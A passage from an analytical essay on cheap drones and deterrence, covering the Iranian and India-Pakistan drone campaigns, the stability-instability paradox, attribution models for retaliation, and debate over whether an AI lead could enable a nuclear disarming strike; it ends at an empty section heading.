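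Iran's campaign depended very little on AI. A standard Shahed flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch. The most advanced feature that CSIS mentions is a jam-resistant navigation system in a drone that fell in the Emirates, apparently built in Russia. CSIS attributes the campaign's effect to production capacity, planning and the combined use of drones and missiles. It discusses AI mainly as an aid to defence, for instance by letting interceptor drones recognise targets and divide them among themselves. Better software might help Iran hit moving ships or find the radars that guide interceptors, but Iran did not need it to keep the Gulf states under attack for weeks.

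### India and Pakistan

In May 2025 India and Pakistan sent large numbers of drones at each other, the first time two nuclear-armed states had done so. On 22 April gunmen had killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir, and the fighting lasted until a ceasefire on 10 May.

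The two governments' accounts of the drones are too inconsistent to give a reliable interception rate. India said Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places on the night of 8 May. Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian drones, including Israeli-made Harops, which can circle while searching for a radar to attack. India brought down many of the Pakistani drones with anti-aircraft guns, so it did not have to use an expensive missile on each. The four-day conflict was too short for either side's factories to affect the outcome.

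Drones neither prevented the conflict nor started it, since India opened with missiles and bombs. Their main effect was to let both governments respond and probe each other's air defences without risking pilots in the days between the first strikes and the ceasefire. One could see this as restraint, because neither side had to choose between doing nothing and launching a much larger air attack. But drones also kept the exchange going, and on the last night both sides attacked air bases.

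The episode was dangerous because the rivals had nuclear weapons, and scholars disagree about whether such weapons make small wars between rivals more or less likely.

### The stability-instability paradox

As early as 1956, Basil Liddell Hart clearly stated the idea behind the stability-instability paradox, that safety from nuclear war may encourage smaller wars. During the Cold War, this idea led some American strategists to worry that the Soviet Union would feel free to invade Western Europe. Matthew Kroenig and the political scientist Robert Trager set out the logic in a formal model and then tested it. The model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager 2015) has two states that can keep the peace, fight a conventional war or strike first with nuclear weapons.

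To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and the first holds land worth 40. A conventional war would reduce its payoff by 10 but give it a 60 per cent chance of winning all the territory. War is therefore worth 60 − 10, or 50, to the first state, so it prefers war to peace. Now suppose that defeat in a nuclear war would mean a loss of 1,000. If its nuclear first strike had a 60 per cent chance of success, striking first would be worth 60 − 400, or −340. The first state would never choose that, so it can start a conventional war and expect the war to stay conventional.

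If the first strike had a 98 per cent chance of success, it would be worth 78 (98 − 20), more than the 50 from conventional war. The other state would see this and want to fire before it lost its weapons. Both would then expect any conventional war to turn nuclear, so both would rather keep the peace. In the model, a more secure nuclear balance therefore makes conventional war more likely.

Kroenig and Trager tested this on pairs of nuclear-armed states between 1950 and 1992, with one observation per pair per year. They called a pair stable if each state could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland, which was true in 306 of the 624 observations. Militarised disputes occurred in 10 per cent of the stable observations and 4 per cent of the unstable ones, or roughly 32 disputes against 14. After allowing for distance, trade, military strength and democracy, they estimated that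 stability raised the yearly chance of a dispute about tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5 per cent.

They also considered whether quarrelsome states might build better nuclear forces, which would produce the same pattern without any paradox. When they controlled for how likely a pair of states was to become stable, the increase shrank but was still roughly fivefold. The result also held when they left out the United States and the Soviet Union, and India and Pakistan.

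The direction of the finding is more convincing than its size. The 95 per cent intervals overlap heavily, running from almost zero to 0.4 per cent for unstable pairs and from almost zero to 3.4 per cent for stable pairs. A militarised dispute can be just a threat or a show of force. The ability to reach the other side's homeland is a crude measure of stability, since a missile that can reach Moscow may still be easy to destroy on the ground. The data also end before India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and before any state had cheap attack drones.

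The May 2025 conflict fits the paradox, but it also fits a rival explanation. Kroenig and Trager acknowledge that nuclear danger can sometimes encourage small wars. If the stronger side holds back for fear of escalation, the weaker side has less to lose by provoking it. Pakistan has the weaker conventional forces, and scholars have debated since the 1999 Kargil war whether nuclear weapons emboldened it. India and Pakistan also fought major wars before either had nuclear weapons, so the Kashmir dispute would probably cause fighting even without them.

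Cheap drones matter under either explanation because they lower the cost of war, which makes it worth fighting for smaller gains. In the example, if drones cut the cost of conventional war from 10 to 2, the value of going to war rises from 50 to 58. A state holding land worth 55 would have kept the peace before, but now prefers to fight.

### Whether cost pressure leads to escalation

The expense of defence could also turn a limited conflict into a larger one. Dar (2026), in *Cost Asymmetry And Escalation Dynamics*, calls this relationship the Escalation Cost Curve. When an attacker keeps sending cheap drones, even failed attacks use up the defender's expensive interceptors. Once the defender uses interceptors faster than its industry can replace them, it has to accept more damage or escalate. Dar applies the idea mainly to long conventional wars, and expects adaptation, the value of the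 targets and help from allies to weaken the effect.

A defender with *S* interceptors that uses *u* a day and receives *r* a day runs out after *S*/(*u* − *r*) days. If it starts with 1,000, uses 60 a day and receives 10, it runs out in 20 days. If cheap interceptor drones handle four-fifths of the targets, it uses only 12 of the expensive interceptors a day and runs out in 500 days. The mix of weapons can therefore decide whether a shortage puts serious pressure on the defender.

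Some events in 2026 resemble the choice Dar describes. According to Fox News, JINSA saw signs that Israel had begun to ration interceptors, letting some cluster munitions through to save its more advanced missiles. Middle East Eye described the United States as racing to destroy Iran's missiles and drones before its own interceptors ran out. Interceptor stocks in Saudi Arabia and neighbouring states were reportedly running low, and the Saudi government threatened to strike Iran if the attacks continued.

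The timing fits Dar's claim less well. The United States and Israel were bombing launchers from the start of the war, well before their stocks ran low, so scarcity cannot have caused that decision. Iranian attacks on Saudi Arabia were also increasing when Saudi Arabia threatened to retaliate, which is reason enough for the threat. Stronger support for the claim would come from cases in which a defender escalated soon after its stocks fell, even though the attacks had not grown worse.

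Ukraine is even harder for the framework to explain. Russia has put Ukraine's defences under this kind of pressure for years, and Dar suggests that defence spending above 10 per cent of national income usually causes long-term economic instability. Ukraine has spent far more than that without giving up. It did escalate by attacking Russian drone factories, but it also found cheaper ways to shoot drones down, and on 27 March 2026 it signed ten-year agreements to supply Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Emirates with its systems, according to BISI's *The Shahed model*. A defender that can buy interceptors for $3,000 each therefore doesn't have to choose between suffering the attacks and escalating.

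Dar's idea is most useful for the period before a defender has adapted. The Gulf states had not yet adapted in March 2026, although Ukraine had been fighting Shaheds since 2022. A state that waits until a war to buy cheap defences may within weeks face the choice Dar describes.

*The Cost Curve as Deterrent* draws the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance, arguing that it makes direct war between great powers unaffordable and could therefore deter it. The paper simulates 14 pairings of attacking and defending weapons and finds that 12 favour America's adversaries. Iran is not a great power, but its case suggests caution about this argument. The price of interceptors was well known after June 2025, yet the United States went to war again eight months later. High costs deter only governments that expect to pay them, and an attacker that plans to destroy the launchers in the first week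 may expect to avoid them.

### An unsettled balance

After reviewing other people's research, Kempkey and colleagues call the direction of the offence-defence balance "genuinely unsettled". Their larger question is whether smaller wars make a war between great powers more likely. They are nearly certain that wars such as Ukraine's speed up the development and spread of military AI. They are much less sure that this makes a great-power war more likely, partly because they do not know whether the new weapons will favour attackers or defenders.

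Their main example of an advantage for defence is Ukraine, but the source they cite is Garfinkel and Dafoe's article on how the balance between offence and defence changes with investment, which appeared in 2019 and so cannot have assessed the present war. On the other side, they cite a 2026 RAND report which suggests that cheap uncrewed systems may give an advantage to whichever country can build the most. Leaders who believe this will feel pressure to outproduce their rivals.

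Part of the uncertainty comes from looking for a single balance between offence and defence. In Ukraine, short-range drones have inflicted heavy losses on forces that try to advance, while long-range drones have made it cheap to bombard cities. The first effect has been fairly steady, but the second has changed within months, as Ukraine's interception rate against jets fell and then recovered. A state and its neighbours can therefore all be safer from conquest and more exposed to bombardment at the same time.

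Kempkey and colleagues treat a defensive advantage as stabilising, as Jervis did. The fighting in Ukraine suggests an exception, because drones that stop an advance protect whoever holds the ground, including an invader who has just taken it. Suppose a strip of land is worth 30 to each of two states, and one of them could seize it by surprise with losses of 10. If the victim would lose 20 in retaking it, the victim will fight for it, and the attacker may end up with nothing. If drones raise those losses to 50, the victim will probably let the land go, and the attacker will have gained 30 for losses of 10. A small state can remove this temptation by keeping drones and trained crews near the border in peacetime, so that the first advance would bring losses as heavy as those of a counter-attack.

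## More armed states and doubt about who attacked

Most of the arguments so far concern two states. When ten states own long-range drones, 45 pairs of them could fight, and if a drone hits a refinery in one of those states, any of the other nine may be responsible.

### Counting pairs

*n* states form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five states form 10 pairs and ten states form 45. If each pair has a 0.2 per cent chance of going to war in any year, independently of the others, the yearly chance of at least one war is 2.0 per cent with five states (1 − 0.998¹⁰) and 8.6 per cent with ten (1 − 0.998⁴⁵). Over a decade, the chances are 18 and 59 per cent. To keep the yearly chance at 2.0 per cent with ten states, the average risk per pair would have to fall by a factor of about 4.5, to roughly 0.044 per cent.

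Counting pairs of states is a harder test for Waltz's side than Choussat's count of holders, in which halving the risk from each holder is enough to offset a doubling in their number. Counting holders makes sense if wars come from the ambitions of particular governments, which would attack somebody however many neighbours they had, while counting pairs makes sense if wars come from quarrels between particular states.

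Either way, the calculation leaves out the wars that states fight without the weapon. If five of the ten states have drones, 10 pairs have them on both sides, 25 on one side and 10 on neither. Suppose the yearly risk of war is 0.2 per cent for a pair with drones on both sides and 0.3 per cent for any other pair. If the other five states then bought drones, the total yearly risk would fall from 11.8 to 8.6 per cent. Starting from zero risk is reasonable for nuclear war, since states without nuclear weapons cannot fight one. But states can fight conventional wars without drones, so counting pairs exaggerates the danger from drones unless they make the average pair more likely to fight than before.

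The risk also varies widely between pairs. Morocco and Taiwan have nothing to fight over, while India and Pakistan have fought repeatedly. If five new owners created 35 new pairs, each with a risk of 0.01 per cent, the total risk would rise by about a third of a percentage point. A single new owner with one bitter rival would add about three times as much if the risk between them were 1 per cent. Range also matters, because a drone that flies 105 kilometres threatens only neighbours, whereas a cyber tool can reach any country with a network.

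The pairs are also not independent. A war can draw in allies, and a third state may attack a rival whose army is busy elsewhere. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 45 pairs either fight at the same time or stay at peace. Each pair still has a 0.2 per cent risk of war each year, and the expected number of pairs at war is still 0.09 a year. But the chance of any war in a given year falls from 8.6 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and that war would involve every state. Where wars tend to spread, treating the pairs as independent makes war look more frequent and smaller than it would be.

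### What the models of many rivals can settle

In *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, the economists Brito and Intriligator (1996) argued that knowing whether each state becomes more or less careful is not enough to tell whether the spread of nuclear weapons makes deliberate nuclear war more likely. A model also has to predict how much each state's behaviour changes. Even if Waltz is right that every state becomes more cautious, the total risk could still rise. In Choussat's count of holders, for example, doubling the number of states raises the total risk if each state's own risk falls by a third, but lowers it if that risk falls by two-thirds.

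Brito and Intriligator thought that most models in economics and political science could not predict the size of the change, and they advised caution about the whole formal debate. That advice also applies to the invented percentages above. They thought that accidents and other unintended acts would probably matter more than deliberate decisions. The threat of retaliation does little to prevent accidents, and each new owner is another possible source of them.

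Drones already cause incidents of this kind. One night in November 2026, residents of the Baltic states took shelter and NATO scrambled fighters after unidentified drones appeared overhead, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Kitört a pánik* (2026). Ukraine was attacking Russian oil ports on the Baltic at the time, and it officially says that Russian jamming often pushes its drones off course. If these were Ukrainian drones pushed off course, nobody had decided to attack the Baltic states, so no threat could have deterred the incursion.

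Cioffi-Revilla (2024), in *Deterrence Among Three to Twelve Nuclear Powers*, reached a more definite conclusion than Brito and Intriligator thought possible. Between two rivals, secure second-strike forces and arms control partly offset the instability of nuclear deterrence. Among three or more, according to Cioffi-Revilla, no levels of armament can make deterrence stable unless the rivals form two alliances, which reduces the problem to two sides. Cioffi-Revilla proposes combining military and diplomatic strategies that together would form a stronger international security regime.

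A simple example, which is not Cioffi-Revilla's proof, suggests how a third rival could make stability impossible. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each missile fired at it destroys half a missile on average. Two states with 200 missiles each are safe from each other, because an attack with all 200 would leave the target with 100. If a third state also has 200, any two of them could together fire 400 and destroy all of the other's missiles. Buying more does not help if all three states end up with the same number *S*, because two of them could still destroy ½ × 2*S* = *S* missiles, the third state's whole arsenal.

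The result depends heavily on how vulnerable the weapons are. If each missile fired destroyed only a quarter of a missile on average, the same rate as in the earlier example of drones hidden one by one, a state facing two attackers would keep half its force, and 200 missiles would again be enough. Destroying everything would take four attackers acting together. Each would have a good reason not to join in, because they would use up their own weapons and be exposed to one another afterwards.

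Other specialists doubt that deterrence changes in kind. NSI (2021), an American research company, considered whether deterrence theory changes with three peer powers and gave the short answer "No". NSI's *Tri-polar Deterrence* qualifies this for a state facing two challengers. The existing theory is enough if the challengers pursue separate disputes independently, but the defender's problem depends partly on how the challengers are related. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because a government can weigh costs and gains as before and still have much more to find out.

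Payne (2022), in *Multilateral Deterrence*, stresses this last difficulty, arguing that the unknown factors multiply with every new entrant. Among n states, 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 different groups could line up against any one of them, which is 1 group with two states, 3 with three and 511 with ten. Most of those groups would never form, but a government has to judge which ones might.

### Retaliating without knowing who attacked

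As more states acquire a capability, the number of suspects after an attack also grows. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) modelled this problem in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, mainly with cyberattacks in mind. Their model has one defender and any number of possible attackers. At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity to attack, and it decides whether to do so. The defender sees only a signal, not the decision itself. The signal stands for everything the defender can learn about the incident, such as the target, the location of the servers and the style of the code.

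The defender has only a noisy signal of whether it was attacked and by whom, so it can make three kinds of mistake. It can miss an attack, as Iran did when it put the damage from Stuxnet down to faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage. It can raise a false alarm, as the Democratic National Committee did in 2018 when it told the FBI about an apparent Russian intrusion that turned out to be a test by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch. And it can blame the wrong attacker, as the Pentagon did in 1998 when it at first attributed intrusions into its networks to Iraq rather than to the three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel who were responsible.

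Retaliating is worth *y* to the defender if the suspect is guilty and *y* − 1 if it is innocent. If the defender thinks a suspect is guilty with probability *β*, its expected gain from retaliating is *y* − (1 − *β*), so it retaliates when *β* is at least 1 − *y*. A defender with a *y* of 0.6 therefore retaliates against any suspect it considers at least 40 per cent likely to be guilty. Each attacker weighs its gain from attacking against the added risk of retaliation.

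The defender's belief about who attacked depends on the signal and on how often each suspect attacks. Suppose two states each attack once a year, and the defender receives a signal that fits both equally well and cannot be a false alarm. Each is 50 per cent likely to be guilty, so the defender retaliates against both. Baliga and colleagues concede that retaliating against two countries for one attack may seem unlikely, and a defender with a *y* below one half would never retaliate against both.

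If the first state now triples its attacks, it accounts for three in every four. After an inconclusive signal, the defender therefore thinks the first state 75 per cent likely to be guilty and the second 25 per cent. That is below the 40 per cent threshold for retaliation, so the second state no longer has to fear retaliation after such a signal, although neither its weapons nor the defender's resolve has changed. It can almost double its own attacks before the defender would retaliate against it again, since 2/(3 + 2) is 40 per cent. If it does, the total rises from two attacks a year to nearly five.

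Retaliating mainly against the most likely suspects can therefore encourage others to attack. Alexander Wolitzky said in MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy* that an instinct to hit back at Russia and China after every cyberattack "gives North Korea and Iran impunity". The effect is limited because suspicion depends on how often each suspect attacks relative to the others. If all the suspects double their attacks, each looks as guilty as before and faces as much retaliation after an attack.

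More suspects can weaken deterrence even if no state becomes more aggressive. If a third state acquires the same weapon and also attacks once a year, each of the three is 33 per cent likely to be guilty when the evidence is inconclusive. The defender then retaliates against none of them, so deterrence fails in those cases.

### Why better detection can backfire

Detecting more attacks can make matters worse for a defender, as an invented example from Baliga and colleagues shows. Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. The two attackers get opportunities equally often. At first, Israel attacks at four-fifths of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half. Iran misses a third of all attacks. Every Israeli attack it detects looks Israeli, but so do half the Saudi attacks it detects.

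Then Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look as if they came from Saudi Arabia. The table shows how Iran's beliefs change as each side adjusts.

| Stage | Chance that Israel is behind an attack that looks Israeli | Chance that Saudi Arabia is behind an attack that looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 76% | 100% |
| After it, with the attackers behaving as before | 76% | 38% |
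| Once Saudi Arabia uses every opportunity | 62% | 56% |
| Once Israel does too | 67% | 50% |

Before the improvement, both figures are above 75 per cent, so Iran retaliates after either signal. Afterwards, an attack that looks Saudi is more likely to be Israeli, so Iran stops retaliating for it. Saudi Arabia then no longer fears retaliation and attacks whenever it can. This makes it a plausible culprit for attacks that look Israeli, so Iran's confidence about those falls below 75 per cent as well. Iran stops retaliating altogether, and both states attack at every opportunity, even though Iran detects more attacks than before.

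Better evidence about who attacked can also lead to more attacks. Suppose the United States retaliates when it is at least 50 per cent sure that North Korea has attacked it. Suspicious traffic from North Korean servers appears in three-quarters of attacks, but also a quarter of the time when there has been no attack. In the model's equilibrium, North Korea attacks at a quarter of its opportunities. American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and find it in a quarter of attacks. Suspicious traffic without the code is now more likely to be a false alarm, so their confidence that it signals an attack drops from 50 to 40 per cent. Because that is below the threshold for retaliation, North Korea can attack more often, and in the new equilibrium it does so at a third of its opportunities.

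These results depend on attackers knowing how good the defender's detection is. A secret improvement can only help the defender. Some improvements that attackers know about also always help, such as reducing false alarms or detecting more of the attacks that the defender can trace to the right state. The practical danger is investing in sensors that find many more incidents without investing in ways to identify who caused them.

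Baliga and colleagues also find that a defender can deter more attacks by committing in advance to a retaliation policy. The best policy is to retaliate more after the clearest signals, and sometimes less after ambiguous ones, because retaliation deters a state only if attacking makes retaliation more likely. If a signal appears one time in three whether or not anyone attacks, retaliating after it deters nobody.

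In the same model, giving the defender a more destructive way to retaliate always strengthens deterrence, but giving it a milder one, such as cheap drones, can weaken deterrence. Suppose an attacker would gain 30. A defender with only bombers retaliates half the time and does harm of 100, so the expected harm is 50 and the attacker is deterred. If the defender then buys drones and, being unsure who is guilty, always sends them instead, the harm is a certain 20 and the attacker gains 10 overall. If the defender had been so reluctant to use its bombers that it retaliated only one time in ten, drones would strengthen deterrence by raising the expected harm from 10 to 20. That still would not deter this attacker but might deter one with less to gain.

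### Cyber tools

Cyberattacks fit the model best, because an attacker can choose which clues to leave. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea and used North Korean internet addresses to disguise the attack. This matches Baliga and colleagues' prediction that an attacker does best to imitate a state that attacks often and whose attacks are easy to recognise, because the victim will readily believe the evidence against that state. A state's reputation for aggression therefore helps other attackers and also lets that state claim it was framed.

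Easily acquired AI could make attacks harder to attribute. If ten states write their attack code with the same open-weight model, analysts will no longer be able to tell those states apart by the style of their code. Defenders will also use AI to find intrusions they would have missed. If they detect more attacks but cannot tell who launched them, they will be in Iran's position in the example. AI might also help analysts link an intrusion to earlier ones by the same state. Its net effect on attribution is unknown, and may differ from its effect on the balance between cyber attack and defence.

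### Drones launched from inside the target country

A long-range drone normally leaves clues about who launched it, because radar may show which border it crossed and its range limits where it could have started. An attacker can remove both clues by smuggling small drones into the country and launching them near the target. Suppose a radar track would have left two equally likely suspects, but a launch from a local car park leaves five. Each is then only 20 per cent likely to be guilty, so the defender that must be 40 per cent sure before responding does nothing.

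Attackers are sometimes willing to be identified. In June 2025, Ukraine struck Russian bombers with drones launched from trucks inside Russia, and then claimed the attack. It had a success to advertise, and it was already at war with Russia, so it had little further retaliation to fear. Secrecy is more valuable to a state that wants to hurt a rival without starting a war.

Governments that have been attacked sometimes also prefer doubt about who did it. After an attack near an Iranian airport in April 2024, for which Israel was the obvious suspect, an Iranian official said the country had not been attacked from outside and spoke of infiltrators. Iranian media described a swarm of drones launched from within Iran. Portfolio's *Lesz most iráni válaszcsapás Izrael ellen* (2024) judged that these accounts were probably meant to spare Iran from having to strike Israel again and risk a general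 war. Although doubt about who attacked weakens deterrence, it can help a government get out of a crisis once an attack has happened.

A government can also invent or exaggerate an attack. In December 2025 Russia said it had shot down 91 Ukrainian drones heading for Vladimir Putin's residence at Valdai. Volodymyr Zelensky called this a "complete fabrication" meant to justify future strikes on Kyiv. The Institute for the Study of War, which can usually verify strikes, found no videos or other public evidence of the attack, as Butt reports in *Did Ukraine launch 91-drone attack on Putin's presidential residence*. In the model the defender is sincerely unsure, but in practice other governments must also decide whether to believe the defender.

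### Drones supplied to proxies

When a state gives drones to armed groups abroad, investigators may be able to tell who built a drone and where it took off, but not who ordered the attack. In July 2026, a dispute of this kind between Saudi Arabia and Iraq ended in air strikes.

On 27 July Saudi Arabia said it had destroyed several drones heading from Iraq towards Riyadh and oil facilities in its Eastern Province, and blamed Iran-backed militias. According to The National's *Baghdad to investigate Saudi Arabia's claims drone attack launched from Iraq* (2026), Saudi Arabia did not release technical details or even the number of drones. The Islamic Resistance in Iraq, an umbrella group of such militias that had claimed similar attacks before, accused the Saudis of making the story up. Meanwhile, the Houthis, the Iran-aligned movement in Yemen, said they had sent drones against the supply line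 carrying crude oil from eastern Saudi Arabia to the Red Sea.

Iraq's prime minister ordered an investigation, but the United States and Saudi Arabia struck Iraq within two days. On 30 July an Iraqi military spokesman said there was still no evidence for the Saudi claim, according to *Iraq Says No Evidence Drone Attack on Saudi Oil Infrastructure Was Launched* (DeCamp, 2026), an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com. Iraq had reason to deny the launches even if they happened, and the Saudis may have had radar data they did not want to publish. Outsiders cannot tell from the public evidence who was right, or whether the Houthis were talking about the same drones.

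The Houthis had claimed attacks on Saudi oil facilities the week before, which made them a natural suspect and gave the Iraqi militias cover. Under the model, the Saudi response removed that cover if the Saudis traced the drones correctly. But if the drones came from Yemen, the strikes punished the wrong country and gave the Houthis no reason to stop.

Iraq and Saudi Arabia had already had the same argument in May, when Saudi Arabia reported three drones from Iraq. Iraq's foreign ministry replied that its radars had recorded none and asked for the Saudi evidence, according to Kurdistan24's *Iraq Denies Drones Entered Saudi Arabia from Its Territory*. On the same day, 17 May, a drone started a fire at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates. One reactor lost its outside power supply and relied on diesel generators for about 24 hours, as the Arms Control Association's *Drone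 Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* reports. The drone had crossed the border from Saudi Arabia, a friendly country, but the Emirati defence ministry said that technical tracking had traced it to Iraq. Nobody claimed the attack. An Iraqi committee then undertook to compare radar and forensic data with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, according to Evrensel (2026), in *Iraq says committee investigating attacks on Saudi Arabia, UAE to analyze data*. The July strikes still took place.

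Even with a drone's wreckage, investigators may not be able to tell who launched it. On 26 November 2026 a drone attack on an air-defence site in Kuwait killed two Italian technicians. Kuwait and Italy blamed Iran, which denied involvement and offered a joint investigation, according to Cyprus Mail's *Two Italians killed in attack on Kuwait site, Iran denies involvement* (2026). Kuwaiti investigators found that the drone was Iranian-made. But according to La Voce di Venezia's *Due tecnici italiani uccisi in Kuwait mentre lavoravano sui radar Skyguard*, the Italian foreign minister, Antonio Tajani, pointed out that groups such as the Houthis and pro-Iranian factions in Iraq also use Iranian drones, and the Iranian news agency Fars suggested that Ukraine might have staged the attack.

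If an investigator put the probability of responsibility at 60 per cent for Iran, 25 per cent for the Iraqi factions and 15 per cent for the Houthis, learning where the drone was made would not change those figures, because all three have Iranian drones. A radar track or an intercepted order would be far more informative. When Mediafax published *Doi italieni au fost uciși într-un atac cu drone în Kuweit*, Italy had announced neither military retaliation nor new sanctions. It might have held back even with proof of who attacked, since it had little to gain from joining the war.

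One way around the problem is to hold a government responsible for any attack launched from its territory. Richard Clarke and Robert Knake proposed this rule for cyberattacks in 2010, and the strikes on Iraq followed much the same logic. The rule gives the host government a strong reason to control armed groups, and Iraq did promise to prosecute anyone involved. But it works only if the host can stop them, and it doesn't punish whoever supplies their weapons. The Associated Press noted in *The UAE says drones that targeted its Barakah nuclear power plant came* (2026), carried by Manila Bulletin, that the militias had in the past given Iran a way to deflect blame. If Iran supplies the drones and Iraq suffers the retaliation, Iran has little reason to stop supplying them.

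NATO governments applied a different rule after drones flew over the Baltic states. They held Russia responsible for the growing number of incursions, wherever each drone came from. This kept stray Ukrainian drones from causing quarrels between allies. But if NATO also retaliated against Russia for every incursion, Russia would be punished for incursions it had not ordered, and would have less to lose by ordering one.

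Baliga and colleagues suggest that mistaken or missing attribution might sometimes stop a conflict from spreading, though they leave this for future research. A state that is wrongly hit in retaliation may do nothing if it cannot tell who attacked it. Such restraint is more plausible after a cyberattack that wipes some files than after a drone attack that kills people, because a government under public pressure to respond to deaths may retaliate against the most likely suspect.

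## Whether a gap in AI endangers nuclear deterrence more than its spread

Most fears about cheap weapons are about how many states will own them. Some analysts worry more that one state will get far enough ahead in AI to destroy a rival's nuclear arsenal before the rival can use it. If they are right, the spread of AI might strengthen deterrence by preventing such a lead.

### How an AI lead could make counterforce possible

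Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. A country with a large AI lead could then afford systems that have always been too expensive. To disarm a rival, it would have to hit the rival's silos before the missiles left them, find and destroy its submarines and mobile launchers, and shoot down whatever survived. Its leaders would also have to be willing to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks expense, rather than physics, has so far prevented countries from disarming rivals this way.

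Parts of the task need little help from AI. Missiles fired from submarines on a low, flat path can cover 2,000 kilometres in about 10 minutes, which leaves the victim's leaders hardly any time to decide. Greater accuracy would also reduce civilian deaths by allowing smaller warheads. If half the attacker's warheads landed within 10 to 15 metres of their targets, a 0.3-kiloton warhead could destroy a silo. Pimpale estimates that such an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make leaders more willing to consider it.

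Finding submarines is much harder. Pimpale proposes radar satellites to detect their wakes, laser satellites that can see up to 200 metres below the surface in clear weather, and uncrewed underwater vehicles to follow the submarines once they are found. To catch surviving missiles, the attacker would place tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

The argument depends on speed as well as cost. Pimpale estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a country with a sufficient AI lead could build the submarine surveillance in two to four years and the missile defences in three to five. A defender would need at least five to seven years to produce new submarines, even with AI doing most of the design. Only the United States and China could plausibly attempt the whole programme.

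### Whether costs would fall far enough

Pimpale illustrates the effect with a nuclear missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. At those prices, an attacker can add missiles for far less than a defender must spend to stop them. If the interceptor's price fell to $100,000 while the missile's stayed the same, defence would become cheap. But that would be a hundredfold fall, and the forecast is for a tenfold one, which would only make the two prices equal.

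Even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, administration for about 21 per cent, and production and launches for 31 to 51 per cent. If AI made research and administration free, total spending would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold fall would also require production costs to drop by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale replies that the price of components also includes a lot of research and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. This makes a large fall plausible, but the evidence for a tenfold one is weak.

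The cost estimate for interceptors in orbit also depends heavily on its assumptions. Pimpale estimates that 100,000 of them would cost about $20 billion, half for building them at $100,000 each and half for launching 1,000 kilograms per interceptor at $100 a kilogram. Launches now cost about $1,600 a kilogram, and in the 1980s the United States expected to pay close to $1 million per interceptor in today's money. With that launch price and interceptors at $1 million each, the total would be $260 billion. A superpower could still afford that over several years, but the total excludes replacements and ground systems.

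The system would also struggle to stop missiles launched from a submarine. Only interceptors that happen to be overhead can reach a missile as it climbs, and each can be used only once. Pimpale estimates that stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors in orbit, so stopping ten from the same place takes 100,000. Stopping all 20 missiles from a submarine that carries that many would take 200,000.

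Pimpale's assumptions about AI look cautious. The longer essay is based on 2026 models doing hour-long software tasks and models managing multi-day ones by the early 2030s, but models already often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Factories, rocket launches and trials at sea are more likely to limit how fast military capabilities develop. Pimpale also considers mass production the biggest uncertainty, because much of what factory workers know is not written down for AI to learn from.

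### Hiding from a stronger power

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment, expect nuclear deterrence to survive. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they accepted that AI could help locate submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors. But seawater blocks radar, the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. The defender can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

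The Cold War gives each side some support. From the 1960s to the 1980s the United States was often able to track Soviet missile submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to respond, which shows that a major power can leave an important part of its deterrent exposed for years. But Winter-Levy said that the American advantage never came close to allowing a disarming strike, because the Soviet Union had other weapons.

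Mobile launchers are easier to find than submarines because they are trucks on roads. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that the launchers are also easy to protect, with nets over roads, decoys and faster driving. None of these requires advanced AI. Pimpale largely agrees, and thinks a defender could cover remote roads with metal mesh and opaque cloth within months, but disagrees with them about what happens before then. Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons in peacetime, so an attacker that struck without warning would not have to search for them.

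The two sides disagree most about missile defence. Winter-Levy mentioned an American plan that could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. The present American system has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting a warhead. Firing four at each warhead raises the chance to 96 per cent but uses up all 44 on 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 is only 63 per cent.

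Cutting off the victim's leaders would not necessarily prevent retaliation either. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks on command networks are the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker, mainly by delaying the response. But an attacker cannot test its code on the real network without risking discovery, and the victim might mistake the test for the start of a war.

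All these defences take time to adopt, so Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than threatened states can respond. A rival could see satellites and interceptors being deployed and would have years of warning, but it might have no warning of better software for analysing intelligence that a state already collects.

### A century of progress in ten years

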